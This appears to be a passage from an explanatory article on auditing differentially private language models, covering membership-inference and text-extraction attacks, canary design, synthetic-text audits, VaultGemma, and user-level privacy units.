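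Swanberg and colleagues warn that developers may use results like theirs to justify weaker protection. That would be a mistake for the hospital's count. An attacker who knows only the population is right 50.4% of the time with or without the noise, but might later learn all the other records. The noise would then still limit the attacker's success to 69%, while an exact count would reveal the target's status with certainty. The hospital could not add the noise after releasing an exact count.

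## Recovering text from language models trained with differential privacy

A language model generates text one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time, each time giving every possible next token a probability. Suppose a hospital takes an existing model and trains it further (fine-tunes it) on the hospital's discharge letters. An attacker can then type the opening of one patient's letter and see whether the model completes it with her real diagnosis. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or to anyone else's letters.

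Auditors usually run this attack with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so each opening has one fixed completion. A membership attacker has an easier task because they already have the whole letter and only check whether the model gives it a higher probability than a model not trained on it would.

The baseline is hard to estimate for natural text because any decent language model can complete "the patient was discharged in stable" without having been trained on the letter.

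### Canaries that resemble real emails

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks on the same models in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

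For their canaries, they asked a version of Gemma to write fake emails that staff at an energy company might have sent around 2000. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks improbable tokens. At a temperature of 0.8, a typical canary is an ordinary note about a delayed propane delivery. At 3, it is mostly a jumble of words from many languages. For comparison, they tried held-out Enron emails, real openings with generated endings, a template filled with invented personal details, random tokens, and a pair of rare tokens repeated 30 times.

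They made 6,000 canaries of each type, put half into the training data and kept the other half as controls. Each inserted canary appeared 1, 3, 10 or 30 times.

In the reconstruction attack, the model is given the first 50 tokens of a canary and must produce the next ten. For each number of edits from zero to five, Mitchell and colleagues counted the completions within that many edits of the true text and subtracted the same count for the controls. Like reconstruction advantage (RAD), this difference excludes what the model could predict from general patterns.

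The membership attack scores each canary by

log P(canary | fine-tuned model) − log P(canary | original model).

The second term corrects for text that is probable anyway. Any threshold on the score gives a true and a false positive rate, which convert to

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

Mitchell and colleagues report the largest μ over all thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side. A small correction keeps the result finite, so an attack that makes no mistakes gets a μ of 7.17. Taking the largest value is reasonable for comparing canaries, but it does not give a guaranteed lower bound, for the reasons Dorseuil and colleagues demonstrated.

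Membership inference worked best on canaries generated at high temperatures, while reconstruction worked best on those generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5. Training on an odd text can clearly change the model's probabilities, but greedy decoding recovers the text only if each of its tokens has become the most probable next token. Canaries made of random tokens worked poorly even for membership inference unless they appeared 30 times. LoRA's limited capacity seems to be the reason, because when Mitchell and colleagues trained all the parameters of a smaller Gemma model, ten copies were enough for near-perfect detection.

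### Auditing the text a model generates

Some organisations keep the fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic text from it. To audit such a release, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 synthetic emails, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on them, and ran the same attacks on that copy. The attacks can work even if a canary never appears in the synthetic emails, because slight shifts in wording across thousands of emails can add up in the second model's weights.

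| Canary | μ, 10 copies | Members caught at 1% FPR, 10 copies | μ, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17% | 0.70 |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 2.50 | 33% | 0.36 |
| Generated, temperature 3 | 2.52 | 24% | 0.26 |
| Real opening, generated ending | 2.04 | 17% | 0.39 |
| Held-out real email | 1.45 | 12% | Not tested |
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2% | Not tested |

An older attack, which counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic text, never exceeded 0.27 on these canaries. The exact values of μ should be read with some caution. At a temperature of 2, identifying 33% of members at a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a μ of 1.9, so the 2.50 must come from a more favourable threshold.

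Completion also worked on the second model, and it worked best at a temperature of 0.8. Membership attacks on the fine-tuned model itself were much stronger, so releasing only synthetic text still gave considerable protection. But Mitchell and colleagues tested only one release size, and in the earlier attack on the RAP generator, accuracy rose steeply with the number of synthetic records.

### Very small amounts of noise

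None of those models was trained with differential privacy. Mitchell and colleagues tested DP-SGD on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, inserting each canary once. They report only membership results from this test. They consider an empirical μ above 1.35 worrying because the attack can then correctly identify 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members.

| Training | Proven μ | μ if a canary enters only a few batches | Canaries with measured μ above 1.35 |
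|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, no noise | No guarantee | No guarantee | Only generated emails |
| Noise multiplier 1/256, about 1,325 steps | 9,300 | 443 (three batches) | Only generated emails, temperatures 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Noise multiplier 1/256, about 2,650 steps | 13,000 | 572 (five batches) | Only generated emails |

After 1,325 steps, even this tiny amount of noise clearly reduced the measured leakage. But the proven values don't guarantee meaningful protection, since a μ of 10 already allows almost perfect membership inference. An auditor who had used only the older canaries would have wrongly passed these models. The experiment doesn't measure how well text completion works at an ε that a developer would publish.

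### A secret with a known baseline

An auditor can avoid the baseline problem by planting secrets that nobody could predict. Suppose each letter contains a random six-digit access code. A blind guess is right one time in a million, so κ is 10⁻⁶.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that the bound 1 − f(κ) covers an attacker who sends any number of prompts and adapts them to the model's answers, as long as the attacker ends by naming one code. If the attacker may submit a list of m codes, κ becomes the chance that the best blind list contains the right one. The paper also constructs a mechanism that reaches the bound for every baseline of the form m/N, which proves that the bound is exact for those baselines. The earlier example of a published digit is this mechanism with one guess and ten candidates. The result settles the conjecture by Kulynych and colleagues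 far more generally than that example did, although DP-SGD may still leak less than the bound allows.

| μ | Highest chance of naming the code | Highest accuracy of a membership guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11,000 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 84% |
| 3 | 4% | 93% |

A model can therefore protect the code well and membership badly.

With such a small baseline, one success is strong evidence against a privacy claim. Suppose a developer claims ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ under substitute adjacency. If the claim is true, the probability that an attack recovers the code is at most e⁴ × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 15,000. If an auditor plants one code, trains the model once and recovers the code on the only attempt, the claim is almost certainly false. A single correct membership guess would be weak evidence, because a coin flip is right half the time.

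The auditor can also plant 1,000 independent codes in one training run. If the attack recovers five of them, the theorem by Swanberg and colleagues gives a lower bound of 7.6 on ε with 95% confidence, ignoring δ.

All of this depends on the secret being random. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open language model, with ε = 4 and canaries written by the original model. They calculated that a secret here needs at least 9.09 bits of entropy (about 545 equally likely values) to keep any attacker's success below 10%. Guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32% of the canaries below 9.09 bits and none of the 39 above, so recovering one of the lower-entropy canaries would not refute the claimed ε.

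A drawback of long random secrets is that failing to recover them is very weak evidence that a model is private. At μ = 2, even the best attack would recover at most about three of 1,000 codes on average. At μ = 1, at least nine audits in ten would recover none, so the auditor could not tell this model from one that leaks nothing.

Short secrets work better for measuring moderate leakage. In the earlier example with ten candidates and μ = 1, the best attack was right 34% of the time, against a baseline of 10%, a difference that is easy to detect with a thousand trials. Swanberg and colleagues used short secrets when they fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD. Each canary consisted of two newly created tokens, one identifying the canary and the other drawn from ten possible secrets. They say that new tokens are essential for an attack to have meaningful success at recovering uniformly random canaries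 from privately fine-tuned language models. This makes the audit artificial, because real text such as a patient's letter doesn't contain tokens created for a test.

### What a failed completion proves

Greedy completion is only one attack, so its failure puts no upper limit on the risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Meta's Llama 1 13B is prompted with one passage, its greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. But if the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, roughly as chatbots do, it produces the exact text with probability 14.3%. Also counting two near-identical continuations raises the total to 35.8%. For some other passages, the exact text has no chance of appearing, while near-copies have a combined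 probability above 85%.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced a way to calculate the probability that a model outputs an exact text, which takes no more compute than greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues extended the calculation to near-copies by following the 20 or so most probable continuations at once. This gives a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy, since it misses less probable near-copies.

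Those models were trained without differential privacy, and greedy decoding may be an even less reliable test of models trained with it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training spreads a model's predicted probability over more tokens. A secret could therefore become a thousand times more probable during training and still not appear in the greedy output.

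An attacker can do better on the six-digit code by calculating the probability of each of the million candidates. If the model represents each digit as one token, as several Gemma models do, this takes about 111,000 evaluations. The attacker can then divide each probability by the original model's probability for the same code and guess the code with the highest ratio. This ratio is the score used in Mitchell and colleagues' membership attack.

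Sometimes, however, reconstruction fails because the model does not contain the information needed to identify the secret text. Che and colleagues trained Pythia-410m on data that made 256 completions of an opening about equally likely, only one of which was the secret. A membership test distinguished the secret from unrelated text perfectly. But an attacker allowed 16 guesses per secret recovered one secret out of 16, the rate expected by chance.

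Che and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-410m with ε between 0.05 and 16, inserting canaries up to eight times, and extracted none of them. How much this shows about the noise depends on the number of copies. On a memorisation score from 0 to 1, canaries inserted once reached only 0.007 in the model trained without privacy, so the noise had almost nothing to prevent. Canaries inserted eight times reached 0.55 in that model but at most 0.006 in the private models, so the noise greatly reduced their memorisation.

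### A model trained privately from the start

Private fine-tuning does not protect the data that trained the original model. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained entirely with DP-SGD on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The accounting uses zero-out adjacency, which compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place, so the general conversion gives ε = 4 for two versions of the same sequence.

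The team took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They counted a completion as memorised if it was identical to the original or within an edit distance of 10%. They found no memorised completions, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages.

The test is large, but it mostly checks cases that the guarantee already covers. In theory, the model has practically no chance of completing an unpredictable passage that occurs in only one sequence, so a hit would have pointed to a bug. A sample spread evenly across the sources probably contains few passages that occur many times. VaultGemma completes some widely repeated text word for word, such as stock snippets of web code, but this is consistent with its guarantee and need not reveal anything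 private.

### What counts as one record

In an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide information that occurs in many. Its privacy unit is the sequence, meaning that neighbouring datasets differ in at most one sequence. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a secret that appears in several sequences, even if they all concern one person.

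VaultGemma's preprocessing splits long documents across sequences and packs short ones together. It could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. The table applies the guarantee once for every sequence that contains the same six-digit code.

| Sequences containing the code | Limit on naming it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,500 |
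| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 89% |

These are worst-case limits, and models may learn repeated facts much more slowly. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, using 512-token sequences as the privacy unit. The training data included 124 Wikipedia articles on AI, mostly about things that did not exist when GPT-J's original data was collected. The researchers chose articles with overlapping subjects so that a private model would have a chance to learn the facts. An automated checker then measured how many claims were correct in articles the models wrote on the same topics.

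| Model | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model showed no sign of having learned the new facts. In a separate experiment that controlled how often each fact appeared, a private model learned a fact only after several repetitions. Under stricter privacy budgets, it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. The private models also tended to state falsehoods instead of omitting what they had not learned, so an attacker who uses such a model to complete a patient's letter may get a convincing but wrong diagnosis.

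A hospital can protect information that repeats across one patient's records by treating all her records as a single unit. This is user-level privacy, which Sinha and McKenna recommend when data maps clearly to users. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audits a user-level system called Private Evolution. A server proposes candidate texts, and each user's device votes for those closest to the user's own records. The server sees only noisy vote totals, which it uses to generate better candidates. The system limits each user's total vote, however many records they have.

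With ε = 1.695 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one round of voting, an attacker could correctly guess a user's six-digit code with probability at most 1 in 65,000, even if the code appeared in all of that user's records. Aketi and colleagues tested only membership inference. Their attacks gave lower bounds on ε of up to 0.68 for users with natural text and up to 1.11 for users made of random strings. This suggests that ordinary users are harder to detect than worst-case users, but it doesn't measure how much of their text an attacker could recover.

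User-level privacy can still fail to protect a secret that appears in several people's records. If the patient has an inherited disease, her sister's letters may mention it under family history, and a guarantee for each patient covers only one sister's letters at a time. When one person has several rows in a table, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, suggests dividing ε by the number of rows and reducing δ too. The hospital could cover both sisters in the same way, by halving ε and reducing δ, but this would require more noise.
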